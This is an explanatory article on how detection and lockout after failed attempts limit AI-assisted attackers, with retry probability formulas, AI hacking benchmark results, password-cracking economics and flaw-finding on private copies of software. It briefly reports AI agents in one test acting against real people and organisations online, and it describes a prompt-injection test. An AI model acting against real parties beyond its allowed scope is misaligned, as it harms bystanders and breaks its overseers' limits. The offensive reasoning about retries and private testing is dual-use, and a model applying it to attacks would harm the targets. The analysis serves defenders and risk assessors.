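# How visible failures limit the number of attempts an AI-assisted attacker gets

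## Why a failed attempt can cost more than computing time

An AI-assisted attacker may have fewer chances left, or none, if a failed attempt sets off an alarm or leads an employee to report a suspicious message or a supplier to refuse an order. Such an attacker is a person or group that uses an AI model for some or all of an attack, which might involve breaking into a computer network, writing deceptive messages, or ordering a restricted material. A model's output varies from run to run, so it may complete a task it failed the time before, and another run often costs only a few dollars. People who assess these risks therefore tend to ask whether a model can do something at all, given enough tries, which is a separate question from whether the attacker will get that many.

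If an attack works 10% of the time and the target ignores failures, an attacker who makes 10 attempts has a 65% chance of at least one success. The chance reaches 90% with 22 attempts and is nearly certain with a hundred. But if half of all failures lead the defender to lock the attacker out permanently, an attacker with the same model and enough money for a hundred attempts succeeds only about 18% of the time. If every failure leads to a lockout, the chance is 10%, no matter how many attempts the attacker can afford.

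A *live attempt* is made against the real target, which may notice it. A *private trial* is made where the target cannot see it, for example on a local copy of the target's software. The *success probability*, p, is the chance that a live attempt succeeds. The *stopping probability*, d, is the chance that a failed live attempt ends the attacker's access to that target. Much of the evidence about p comes from *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks where evaluators test human or AI attackers. Often nobody defends these networks, so a failed attempt cannot end the attacker's access and d is zero.

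### Success in k tries

*Single-attempt success* is the chance that an attack works when the attacker gets only one attempt. *Best-of-k success* is the chance that at least one of k attempts works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and best-of-k success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Researchers often write the chance of success in one attempt as pass@1 and the chance of at least one success in k attempts as pass@k, a notation from tests of program-writing. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred, as measured by automatic tests. According to the paper, the second figure assumes an oracle that already has the tests and can pick out the right answer. A programmer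 usually has no such oracle, but an attacker often does, since they can see whether a stolen password opens the account.

The engineer Marc Brooker dislikes pass@k for everyday use. Brooker (2026) calls it "exponentially forgiving" because almost anything looks good at some fairly low k, while a person who sees a tool work once in ten tries concludes that the tool is junk. Brooker makes an exception for simple tasks with reliable checking and no human in the loop. An attack on a target that never reacts can come close to meeting these conditions.

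A model's average success rate can give quite a different impression from the number of scenarios it solves at least once. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 28% of attempts on a set of long, multi-stage attack scenarios, but it solved 7 of the 11 scenarios at least once. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59% for the newer GPT-6 Astra, which solved 9 of 10 scenarios at least once. The average is more relevant when the target reacts to the first failure, while the number solved at least once is more relevant when the attacker is patient and the target doesn't react to failures.

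If assessors working from test records measure p from a handful of runs and put the result into the formula above, the answer will be too low on average, as Chen and colleagues showed. This happens because errors in the measured p do not cancel once the formula raises 1 − p to a power. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by making more runs than k, 200 per problem, and then calculating how often a random k of those runs would include a success.

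### What a success costs when failures are free

In December 2025 Irregular, a company that tests the offensive hacking skills of AI models, proposed measuring *expected cost per success*, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of runs that succeeded. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two examples from one leading model of the time. In the first, the model had to exploit the incorrect use of a cryptographic scheme. It succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. The second combined lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others inside a network) with the exploitation of a recently published flaw. The model succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success.

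Almost all of that money went on failures. The successful runs cost only $2.87 and $7.15 on average, because a run stops when it reaches its goal, while a failing run continues to its limit. Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved when the success rate is low but the total cost of achieving a success is manageable. By the same reasoning, a rise in the success rate from 0% to 1% matters a good deal. Testers who report that a model never solved a task should also state how much they spent before giving up, since failure after $10,000 of attempts is stronger evidence of difficulty than failure after $2.

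The figure also depends on how long each run may last. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers joint work by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, reports that cost per success is high when runs are short, because few succeed. It falls as runs get longer, then rises again as the extra time goes to runs that have already made a fatal mistake. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. An attacker can therefore spend money on more attempts or on longer ones, and longer ones raise p.

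Irregular says its metric fits attackers with limited resources, typically not states, who target many systems and can tolerate failing against most of them. They can try many targets at once and return to the same one, since a failed cyberattack may leave the system unchanged and the same route of attack open. Failure has few consequences for them because attacks are hard to attribute. Defenders have to pick out real threats from many failed attempts and harmless traffic, and thorough monitoring can cost more than the attack.

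Irregular also said that its metric does not fit attacks by a skilled group, often working for a state, on one particular live system. In these attacks, a failed attempt can cause legal or political trouble, alert the defenders, lead them to harden the system, or permanently close that route into the system. Irregular suggested that it may matter more in such cases whether the attacker can reach a very high chance of success within a few attempts. It gave no formula for this, though a simple one exists.

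### When each failure can end the series

Suppose that the attacker has the means for k live attempts, that each succeeds with probability p, and that each failure ends the series with probability d. For attempt number i to be the winning one, the attacker has to get that far, so each of the i − 1 earlier attempts must have failed without ending the series. A single attempt does that with probability

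q = (1 − p)(1 − d).

Attempt i is therefore the winning one with probability p × q^(i−1). Adding these up over all k attempts gives the overall chance of success, P:

P = p(1 − q^k) / (1 − q).

As k grows, q^k shrinks towards zero. Since 1 − q is the same as p + d(1 − p), the overall chance tends to

p / (p + d(1 − p)).

In this last expression, every live attempt has one of three outcomes: the attacker wins, the defender ends the series, or nothing is settled and the attacker tries again. Unsettled attempts only delay the result, so the attacker's overall chance of success depends on how likely the attacker is to win on a given attempt compared with how likely the defender is to end the series. A larger budget does not change that ratio.

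It helps to turn P back into a number of attempts. The *effective number of attempts* is the number of unpunished attempts that would give the same overall chance of success as the punished series. Solving P = 1 − (1 − p)^m for m gives

m = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p).

For an attack with p = 0.1 and the means for 100 attempts, the results are as follows.

| Stopping probability (d) | Overall chance of success (P) | Average number of live attempts made | Effective number of attempts |
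|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost 100% | 10 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 9.2 | 24 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 5.3 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 18% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 1 |

Even a 1% chance of being shut out after each failure removes three quarters of the effective attempts, but it barely changes the overall chance of success, because an attack this good usually succeeds before it is shut out. When the chance of being shut out, d, is 10%, the attacker's odds are close to even. The series then lasts about five attempts on average, and all the attempts after the eleventh add only 5 percentage points to the chance of success. In general, the odds are even when d = p / (1 − p), where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. For small p, this is about p itself, so if a failure is more likely to end the series than an attempt is to succeed, the attacker will probably lose, however many attempts the budget allows.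 For Irregular's challenge, where p is 1.7%, a d of 2% would be enough to make the attacker more likely to lose than win.

When p is small compared with d, the overall chance P is close to p/d, ln(1 − P) is close to −p/d, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the effective number of attempts approaches 1/d. With d = 0.1, it is 7.1 for an attack that works 10% of the time, 9.6 for one that works 1% of the time, and just under 10 for one that works 0.1% of the time. The effective number can never exceed 1/d, which is also the average number of attempts an attacker who never succeeded would make before being shut out. So even if p is unknown, a target that shuts out one failed intruder in five allows the equivalent of at most five attempts with no risk of being shut out.

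Against such a target, a better model helps the attacker more than a bigger budget. At d = 0.5, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 leaves the overall chance of success at 18%, while raising p from 10% to 20% lifts it to 33%. AISI's finding about longer runs is relevant here because spending more on each attempt may improve it, though a longer live attempt probably also gives the defender more to notice.

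The stopping probability, d, does not change the expected computing cost per success. The possibility of stopping early reduces the average number of attempts per target and the chance of success by the same factor, so an attacker who moves from target to target still pays an average of $224 per success at Irregular's 1.7% challenge. But the attacker goes through more targets as d rises. Each success takes one target when d = 0, about 7 when d = 0.1, about 30 when d = 0.5, and about 59 when d = 1. This hardly matters to a criminal with a list of ten thousand companies, but the $224 average is close to meaningless for someone who wants one particular system, because they have no other target to move to.

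Assuming that every attacker fails the average number of times can greatly understate the chance of a breach. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) uses a closely related model, with the same logarithmic conversion and a chance of detection on each attempt. An attacker has to break several defences in turn, and a broken defence stays broken. In one example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 defences, and each attempt has a 5% chance of breaking a defence and a 5% chance of being detected. Lohn put the chance of even one breach below 5%, but that calculation assumes every attacker fails 285 times, the average before breaking all 15 defences. Real attackers would vary, and those who need far fewer attempts are the most likely to escape detection. Applying the stopping formula gives an attacker a 51% chance of passing each defence undetected and about a 1 in 22,000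 chance of passing all 15. Four or five of the 100,000 attackers would be expected to get through, and the chance of at least one breach is about 99%.

Lohn's broader conclusion that a modest number of extra defences can offset an enormous increase in attackers still holds after the correction. It takes about 22 defences to bring the chance back under 5%. But a risk estimate based on the typical attacker can be wrong by a very large factor when there are many attackers.

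### Where the model is too simple

A real failure may weaken the next attempt without ending the series. The defender blocks one address, resets one password or warns one department, and the attacker can continue with a lower p. How much this matters depends on whether p keeps falling. If each failure halves p, starting from 10%, the overall chance of success is 19%, nearly the same as with a stopping probability of one half. An assessor can then use the share of p lost at each failure as a rough stand-in for d. But if the first failure cuts p from 10% to 1% and it stays there, the attacker still has a 67% chance of succeeding within a hundred attempts, and will eventually get in if they persist. Failures can also raise p if the attacker learns from them. Lohn's attackers learn in a limited way, since they never have to break the same defence twice.

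The formula also assumes that attempts on one target are independent, which may not be true. Suppose an attack always works on 10% of targets and never works on the rest. A tester who tries it once on each of many targets will record a success rate of 10%, the same p as in the table. But an attacker who fails once against a given target will also fail on every retry, even when d is zero.

When problems differ in difficulty, repeated attempts succeed less often than the average success rate suggests. Chen and colleagues published three sample problems that Codex solved in a single try with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The average is 36%, and a hundred tries at a uniform 36% would practically never all fail, but a hundred tries at the third problem all fail 61% of the time. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports the same pattern across whole benchmarks. The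 chance of failing every attempt at a single problem falls quickly, at a rate set by that problem's success rate, but a large enough group of very hard problems slows the overall improvement. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) proved that if p is the average success rate over differing problems, 1 − (1 − p)^k is only an upper bound on the average chance of success within k attempts. Actual success levels off at the share of problems that the model can ever solve. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), from the company Bud Ecosystem, derives the same bound for security work.

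Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read. An automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 9.26% of all attempts succeeded. If every attempt had carried the same independent chance of success, the attacker would almost certainly have breached all 40 scenarios. It breached 31, about as many as 15 independent attempts per scenario would be expected to breach. With Anthropic's injection detectors switched on, the success rate per attempt dropped to 2.05%. Independent attempts at that rate would be expected to breach about 39 scenarios, but the attacker breached 18. The test did not penalize failures, so the whole shortfall comes from differences between scenarios. Anthropic calls the set-up deliberately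 permissive and notes that repeated attempts raise a real attacker's chance of detection.

It can be impossible to tell from success counts alone whether targets survive because they are invulnerable or because attackers were locked out. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* describes a population in which each attempt has a 19% chance of success against about 53% of targets and no chance against the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt is 10%, and with more attempts the share of fallen targets climbs towards 53%. The stopping model produces the same curve when every target is vulnerable, each attempt has a 10% chance of success (p = 0.1) and each failure has a 10% chance of causing a lockout (d = 0.1). Noticing failures gains a defender nothing in the first case, because the surviving targets were never at risk, but it is the only defence in the second, where a defender who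 stops doing it will lose nearly every target. Finding out which case applies requires checking whether attackers still had access after they failed.

Bay and Yearick use an "effective number of samples", which measures how precisely a set of correlated attempts estimates an average success rate. It is sound for that purpose, but it does not give the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* shows this by constructing a second population, with the same average and the same correlation between attempts, in which attempts eventually succeed against every target.

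Finally, d applies to a single target, and many attackers do not care which target they get. An attacker who would accept any of n targets has n first attempts, even if every target blocks them after a single failure, provided that the targets do not learn of each other's warnings. With p = 0.1 and d = 1, one target gives a 10% chance of success and 22 targets give 90%. For Irregular's 1.7% challenge, 41 targets are enough for even odds. Irregular had this situation in mind for its metric, and it resembles what the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described in November 2026. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents that involved AI hacking frameworks. The agency found that these tools made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that none of the weaknesses they exploited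 was new.

The n first attempts help the attacker less if the targets resemble each other. Lohn observes that a worm or botnet, which repeats one technique, tends to succeed every time or fail every time against a given set of defences, so attempts on targets with the same defences will tend to have the same result. The first attempts also help less if a failure at one target leads the others to protect themselves. Suppose that each of a hundred targets allows one attempt, and that one failure in ten produces a warning that all the rest act on in time. The attacker's overall chance of success is then 53%, the same as against a single target with d = 0.1, because the stopping probability now applies to the whole group.

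## Failures the target never sees: stolen password files and private copies of software

The calculations so far assume that the target can see every failure. Failures limit an attacker far less when most of them happen where the target can't see them. Password guessing shows how large the difference is, because an attacker can try the same guesses on a login page or on a stolen password file.

### Guessing passwords online and offline

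The service behind a login page receives every wrong guess and can count them. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the current digital identity guidelines (SP 800-63B) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tells services to disable a password after at most 100 consecutive failures on one account. The account holder must then set up a new one. NIST chose 100 as a compromise between the risk of a lucky guess and the trouble of recovering accounts, and it lets agencies set a lower limit. The count should reset when the rightful user logs in.

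In the stopping model, d is zero for the first 99 failures and one for the hundredth. How well this protects an account depends on how good the guesses are. Against a random six-digit code, 100 guesses have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. Passwords that people choose are much easier to guess. *Password Guessing Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes a language model that guesses passwords from personal information about the account holder. Within 100 guesses, it found the passwords of between 12.54% and 31.63% of ordinary users in real-world password data. A cap limits the number of guesses but not the preparation behind each one, so NIST also requires services to reject passwords on a list of common or compromised ones. The list only has to cover what an attacker would probably try before the lockout, and NIST sees little benefit in making it much longer.

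The cap stops mattering if an attacker steals the service's password records. A careful service stores a *hash* of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to run backwards. When someone logs in, the service hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief can test guesses the same way on their own computer, and the service never learns about the wrong ones. Most services also mix a random value, called a salt, into each password before hashing it, so that two people with the same password have different hashes. This forces the thief to work on each account separately, but it does not limit the number of guesses.

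In *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, Florêncio, Herley and van Oorschot (2014) estimated that a defender should expect at most about a million guesses per account from an online attacker, and at least about a hundred trillion (10^14) per account from a serious offline attacker. They used the same figures in *Pushing on String* (2016). The offline figure assumes 1,000 graphics processors, each making 10 billion guesses a second for four months, with the work divided among a million accounts. Both figures are rough, and faster hardware since then will have raised the offline one.

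The online estimate of a million guesses is 10,000 times NIST's cap, so it applies to a service that limits guessing weakly or not at all. At 100 guesses a second, an attacker would need less than three hours to make them. The three researchers saw few good reasons for a service to allow even hundreds of thousands of guesses, since people who have forgotten a password rarely try more than a dozen.

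*Pushing on String* calls the range between a million and a hundred trillion guesses a "don't care" region, because extra password strength within it makes no difference to either an online or an offline attack. A password that withstands two million guesses and one that withstands a billion are both safe online, and both fall offline. Few organisations get their users to choose passwords strong enough to lie beyond this region. At Carnegie Mellon University, which required at least eight characters of four different types, 48% of passwords were guessed within a hundred trillion attempts. *Pushing on String* argues that an attacker on a corporate network needs at most a tenth of the accounts to reach nearly everything.

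Changing how the service stores passwords does more than asking users for stronger ones. If each guess takes a hundredth of a second to compute, the same 1,000 processors can make about 10 billion guesses against each of 100 accounts in four months. That is far fewer than before, but still a hundred million times NIST's cap. A more complete remedy is to compute the stored value with a secret key that never leaves a separate piece of hardware. Nobody can then check a guess against the stolen file without that hardware, so every guess is again a live attempt that the defender can count. NIST recommends a step of this kind and considers brute-force guessing impractical as long as the key stays secret.

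The thief also has to steal the file from a live system, where the defender may notice. The 2014 paper found that offline guessing played a part in only a minority of recently reported breaches. If the service discovers the theft and resets every password, the passwords the thief has worked out no longer work on that service. If nobody notices, the thief can log in on the first attempt with a password already known to be right, so a cap of 100 failures doesn't prevent the break-in.

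### Searching for flaws on a local copy

Attackers can get a copy of most widely used software without stealing it. Open-source programs are free to download, source code included, and commercial ones are for sale. An attacker can therefore look for flaws in a private copy of the software a target machine runs, and the machine's owner doesn't see the failed attempts.

Anthropic has described doing this with its own model to report the flaws to the people who maintain the software. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, put each program and its source code in a container isolated from the internet and other systems, then asked the model to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be, ran the program to test the guess, and repeated this until it had either demonstrated a flaw or had nothing to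 report. Each run focused on a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. This kept the runs from finding the same flaw hundreds of times.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 in total. The most serious finding was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash OpenBSD machines over a network, and there were several dozen others. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The $20,000 is a better guide to what an attacker would have to spend on a similar search. If the model had experimented on someone's live server instead of a private copy, every crash would have caused an outage for the owner to investigate.

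A local copy also makes success easy to recognise. Most of the flaws in Anthropic's account are mistakes in how a program handles memory, and a tool called AddressSanitizer detects these reliably while the program runs. When Anthropic used this kind of check with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, it sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bug reports, and all of them were real. The check does not work for logic flaws, where the program performs no invalid operation but does something its designers did not intend, such as letting someone log in without a password. For those, a searcher has to rely more on the model's judgement or on human review.

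An attacker also needs an *exploit*, a working way to use the flaw to gain something. Trying to build one on a copy of the software can correct a misreading of the code. Anthropic's researchers say they might have dismissed one flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, because a standard protection seemed to make it harmless. The model built a working exploit, and the protection turned out not to cover that code.

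In a test on Firefox, the quality of the model mattered more than the number of runs. Opus 4.6 turned known flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Even several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, did not produce a working remote exploit. The model found many flaws, but the kernel's other defences kept it from exploiting any that an attacker could trigger remotely. It did build exploits that gave full control of the machine to someone who already had an ordinary account on it.

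Carlini and colleagues conclude that protections that work by making an exploit tedious to build may become considerably weaker, because a model can easily do the tedious work on a local copy of the software. They expect protections that put a hard barrier in the way to hold up better.

### Practising for a target that remembers

In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Princeton researchers Wei, Stroebl and colleagues build this distinction into a proposal for testing AI models. They call a target *non-stateful* if the attacker can return it to its starting condition after a failure or use identical copies, as with a program file on the attacker's own computer. A login page that locks accounts is *stateful*, because earlier failures affect what happens next.

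Their experiments used an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, a model anyone can download. On 36 test tasks from a hacking competition for high-school students, the agent's average single-attempt success rate was 58%. The researchers then spent less than $36 on eight hours of computing on one high-end graphics processor. This raised the success rate to over 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%.

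The larger figure counts success within several attempts, while the 58% is for one. Two independent attempts at 58% would already succeed 82% of the time, so a gain of this size is unsurprising when failures have no consequences. In the most effective method, the model reviewed what had gone wrong after each failure and rewrote its instructions for the next try. An attacker can easily do this on a copy, but not on a target that locks them out after the first mistake.

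For stateful targets, which keep track of failed attempts, Wei and colleagues allowed one attempt and counted only improvements in single-attempt success. Many real targets are less strict, such as a login page that tolerates 99 failures. With only one attempt, all the improvement has to come from practice on other material, which an attacker might assemble by studying the target and imitating its behaviour. After the researchers retrained the model on 33 of its own successful runs from a separate set of 54 practice tasks, it did better on the test tasks. Having the model redesign the agent's working procedure also helped. Both methods need more computing than simple retries, so a small computing budget improves an attacker's chances less against a stateful target.

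Preparing for one attempt can also conflict with preparing for many. When the researchers retrained the model for twice as long, its single-attempt success on the practice tasks rose, but its answers became less varied. Its best-of-k success fell at larger values of k because later attempts too often repeated earlier ones. The longer retraining may therefore suit an attacker with one live attempt, but it is worse for an attacker with hundreds.

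### What a private check adds to one live attempt

A private trial raises p for the live attempt that follows it. Suppose that an AI model produces candidate attacks, of which 10% would work on the target. The attacker tests each candidate on a local copy, and the test passes 90% of the good candidates and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 candidates, nine of the 10 good ones pass, and so do nine of the 90 bad ones. A candidate that passes therefore works on the target half the time, and the attacker has to produce five or six candidates, on average, to get one that passes.

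In general, if the check passes a good candidate with probability s and a bad one with probability f, a candidate that has passed will succeed with probability

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The same result is simpler in odds. Before the check, the odds of success are 1 to 9. A pass multiplies them by s/f, which is 9 in this example, so they become even. The chance that a passing candidate works depends on the check only through this ratio. A much stricter check that passed 9% of good candidates and 1% of bad ones would also give a 50% chance, although the attacker would need ten times as many candidates. If candidates cost only a few dollars each, an attacker can afford to throw away most of the good ones.

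The table shows the effect on an attacker who has the means for 100 live attempts, using the stopping formula from the previous section.

| Stopping probability (d) | Overall chance without the check (p = 0.1) | Overall chance with the check (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 92% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 67% |
| 1 | 10% | 50% |

The check helps most where failure has the most severe consequences. When d is 1, a single checked attempt is worth between six and seven unchecked attempts with no risk of lockout. The limit of 1/d on the effective number of attempts does not rule this out, because it compares attempts of equal quality and the check improves quality. An assessor who measures p from unchecked runs and then applies a realistic d may therefore underestimate an attacker who has a good copy to practise on.

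If the check never passes a bad candidate, f is zero and the one live attempt is certain to succeed on a target identical to the copy, however small p was at the start. A stolen password hash comes very close to this, as long as the password has not changed. On Irregular's 1.7% challenge, an attacker with a perfect copy and a perfect check would spend an average of $224 to find an attack that works and would then need one live attempt. Without them, the same attacker would fail more than 98% of the time against a target with d = 1.

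A second check with the same error rates would multiply the odds by nine again and raise the chance of success to 90%, if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. Running the same test twice on the same copy does not achieve this, because a candidate that passed due to some peculiarity of the copy will usually pass again.

### When the copy differs from the target

A test on a private copy is less reliable the more the copy differs from the target. The target may run another version of the program, have different settings, or use security software that the copy lacks. The attacker may also need information that exists only on the live machine. For example, the FreeBSD exploit in Anthropic's account depended on values that differ between machines, including roughly when a particular service had started.

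Suppose there is an even chance that the copy matches the target in every way that matters, and that if it doesn't, passing on the copy has no effect on a candidate's chance against the target. A candidate that passes the check in the example then succeeds 50% of the time if the copy matches and 10% of the time if it does not, or 30% overall. A perfect check would raise this only to 55%. More private trials would not help, because they cannot show whether the copy matches the target. With the perfect check, one failed live attempt would prove that it does not, and the next candidate would have only a 10% chance.

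An attacker can't copy a particular person's judgement. They can test a deceptive message on an accomplice or ask an AI model to play the recipient, but the real recipient may have been warned or may know how the supposed sender usually writes. If the stand-in accepts good and bad messages equally often, s/f is 1 and the chance of success stays at 10%, no matter how many messages the attacker tests.

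A defender's response is just as hard to copy. Whether a security team investigates an alert can depend on who is on duty, what else has happened that week, and how many false alarms the team has handled recently. An attacker may own the same monitoring software and still not know any of this. Private trials can therefore raise p a great deal while revealing little about d, and the attacker may not learn how the defender treats a failure until one happens.

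### The seizure of AVCheck

Criminals can obtain the same antivirus software as their victims and test their malware (malicious software) on their own copies. *Counter-antivirus services* make this convenient by testing a customer's malware against many products, so that the customer knows before an attack whether a victim's scanner is likely to detect it. In May 2025 police took one of the largest of these services, AVCheck, offline. According to the Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* (2025), the Dutch force worked with authorities in the United States and Finland to disrupt cybercriminals at the earliest stage of their work.

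In the American part of the operation, authorities seized four web domains and a server on 27 May. According to *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* (2025), from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, the sites also offered *crypting*, which hides malware from antivirus programs. Investigators bought services undercover to confirm their purpose, and court documents allege that email addresses and other data linked the services to known ransomware groups, which extort money by locking victims out of their systems.

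A test on somebody else's service is hidden from the intended victim, but not necessarily from the people who run the service or from police who investigate it. The Dutch police said their investigation had produced key evidence about AVCheck's administrators and users. They also set up a fake login page to confront users and warn them off. Subscribers whose failed tests had been private now had reason to worry that the police knew who they were. The investigation continued after the seizure. Red Hot Cyber's *AVCheck Malware Service Shut Down* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Dutch authorities announced the arrest at Schiphol Airport of a 33-year-old man suspected of running AVCheck. SC Media's *Suspected AVCheck mastermind arrested in Netherlands* adds that he had reportedly left for the United Arab Emirates around the time of the takedown.

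Neither police announcement gives figures for malware attacks before and after the seizure, so its effect on victims is hard to judge. The seizure probably did most harm to criminals who could not easily do the testing themselves. A capable group can still buy the antivirus products and run its own tests. Attackers cannot get around a secret key for password hashes in this way, because the defender keeps the only means of checking a guess. Antivirus makers cannot easily keep testing to themselves while they sell scanners that run on customers' own computers.

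## Tests without defenders: the AI Security Institute's simulated networks

Most of the success probabilities so far have been invented or have come from single, narrow tasks. Some of the most widely reported figures for a complete intrusion into a company network come from the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. During 2026, AISI's best published result rose from 3 successful runs in 10 on a weakly protected network to 12 in 12 on a much better protected one. Nobody was defending either network during the attacks, so a failed run used only time and computing power.

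### How an AI agent attempts a range

AISI also tests models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the attacker exploits a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. These test one skill at a time, whereas a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists among the weaknesses of such challenges that they represent defensive monitoring poorly, and describes AISI's plans for more realistic networks that include defensive tools.

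On a range, the model works through an agent, a program that lets it run commands and see the results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard design AISI used on a range called The Last Ones. The model reasons about what to do next, does it, reads the output and repeats. It has the tools of Kali Linux, an operating system made for security testing, and some more specialised ones. When the record of the run grows too long, the agent condenses it so the model can continue, up to 100 million tokens.

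The runs are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the next. A range therefore allows private trials. However, AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that in July 2026 some agents in another AISI test acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small company network. The attacker has to take sensitive data from a protected internal database, which requires surveying the network, stealing login details, moving from machine to machine and figuring out how unfamiliar software works. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and estimates that a human would need 20 hours for them. A run that stops early gets credit for the steps it completed, but it counts as a solve only if the model finishes all 32.

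AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was still making progress near the token limit, so AISI expects that a higher limit would have improved the result.

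AISI also says that the range is easier than many real networks. It has no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalized for actions that would set off security alerts. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network, but that the test does not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Suppose p is 0.3, as the three solves in ten suggest. An attacker who gets ten attempts with no risk of lockout has a 97% chance of at least one success. If half of all failed runs end in a lockout (d = 0.5), the chance falls to 46%, and if every failed run does, it falls to 30%. At d = 0.5, ten attempts give the same chance of success as only 1.7 attempts without lockouts.

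The average of 22 steps is some evidence about which value of d is realistic. Since three runs completed all 32 steps, the other seven averaged about 18. A typical failed run therefore got more than halfway, and on a monitored network it would have given defenders a lot to notice. But it might also have left the attacker with stolen passwords or control of several machines to use in the next attempt. The test can't show which effect would matter more, because the range had no defenders.

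Ten runs is also a small sample. The usual 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 is about 7% to 65%. Ten unpunished attempts would give only about even odds of at least one success if the true rate were 7%, but would be almost certain to produce one if it were 65%.

A month later AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The new version solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). The Decoder describes Cooling Tower as a simulated industrial control system that no model had beaten before.

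If the measured success rates are accurate, the improvement on The Last Ones doubles the chance of success from 30% to 60% for an attacker who gets only one attempt, but raises it only from 97% to more than 99.9% for an attacker who gets ten. The comparison is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If two equally good models solved the test nine times in twenty runs between them, the newer one would lead by at least this much about 18% of the time. The solves on Cooling Tower make a real improvement more likely.

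### Zero Energy

AISI had said in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show differences between the best models. It then built several harder ranges, and on 1 December 2026 it announced results on the hardest, Zero Energy. The Last Ones contains a route that its designers included for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that Zero Energy has no such route and has stronger security controls. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) adds that the designers considered in advance how someone might attack the network, and that the design went through a security review.

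*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to hold out for much longer.

| Model (all from OpenAI) | Runs solved | Median time per solve | Median cost per solve |
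|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run.

Three conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to stop its models from helping with cyberattacks, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the released version. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The success rate might have been lower on the network AISI meant to build.

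Zero Energy is a *hardened* network, meaning its builders removed weaknesses and limited what an intruder could do with any that remained. Hardening lowers p, but it raises d only if a person or automatic system also responds to a failed intrusion by shutting the intruder out. The twelve solves show that the hardening was not enough to stop this model, but they are not evidence of how the model would fare against people who respond.

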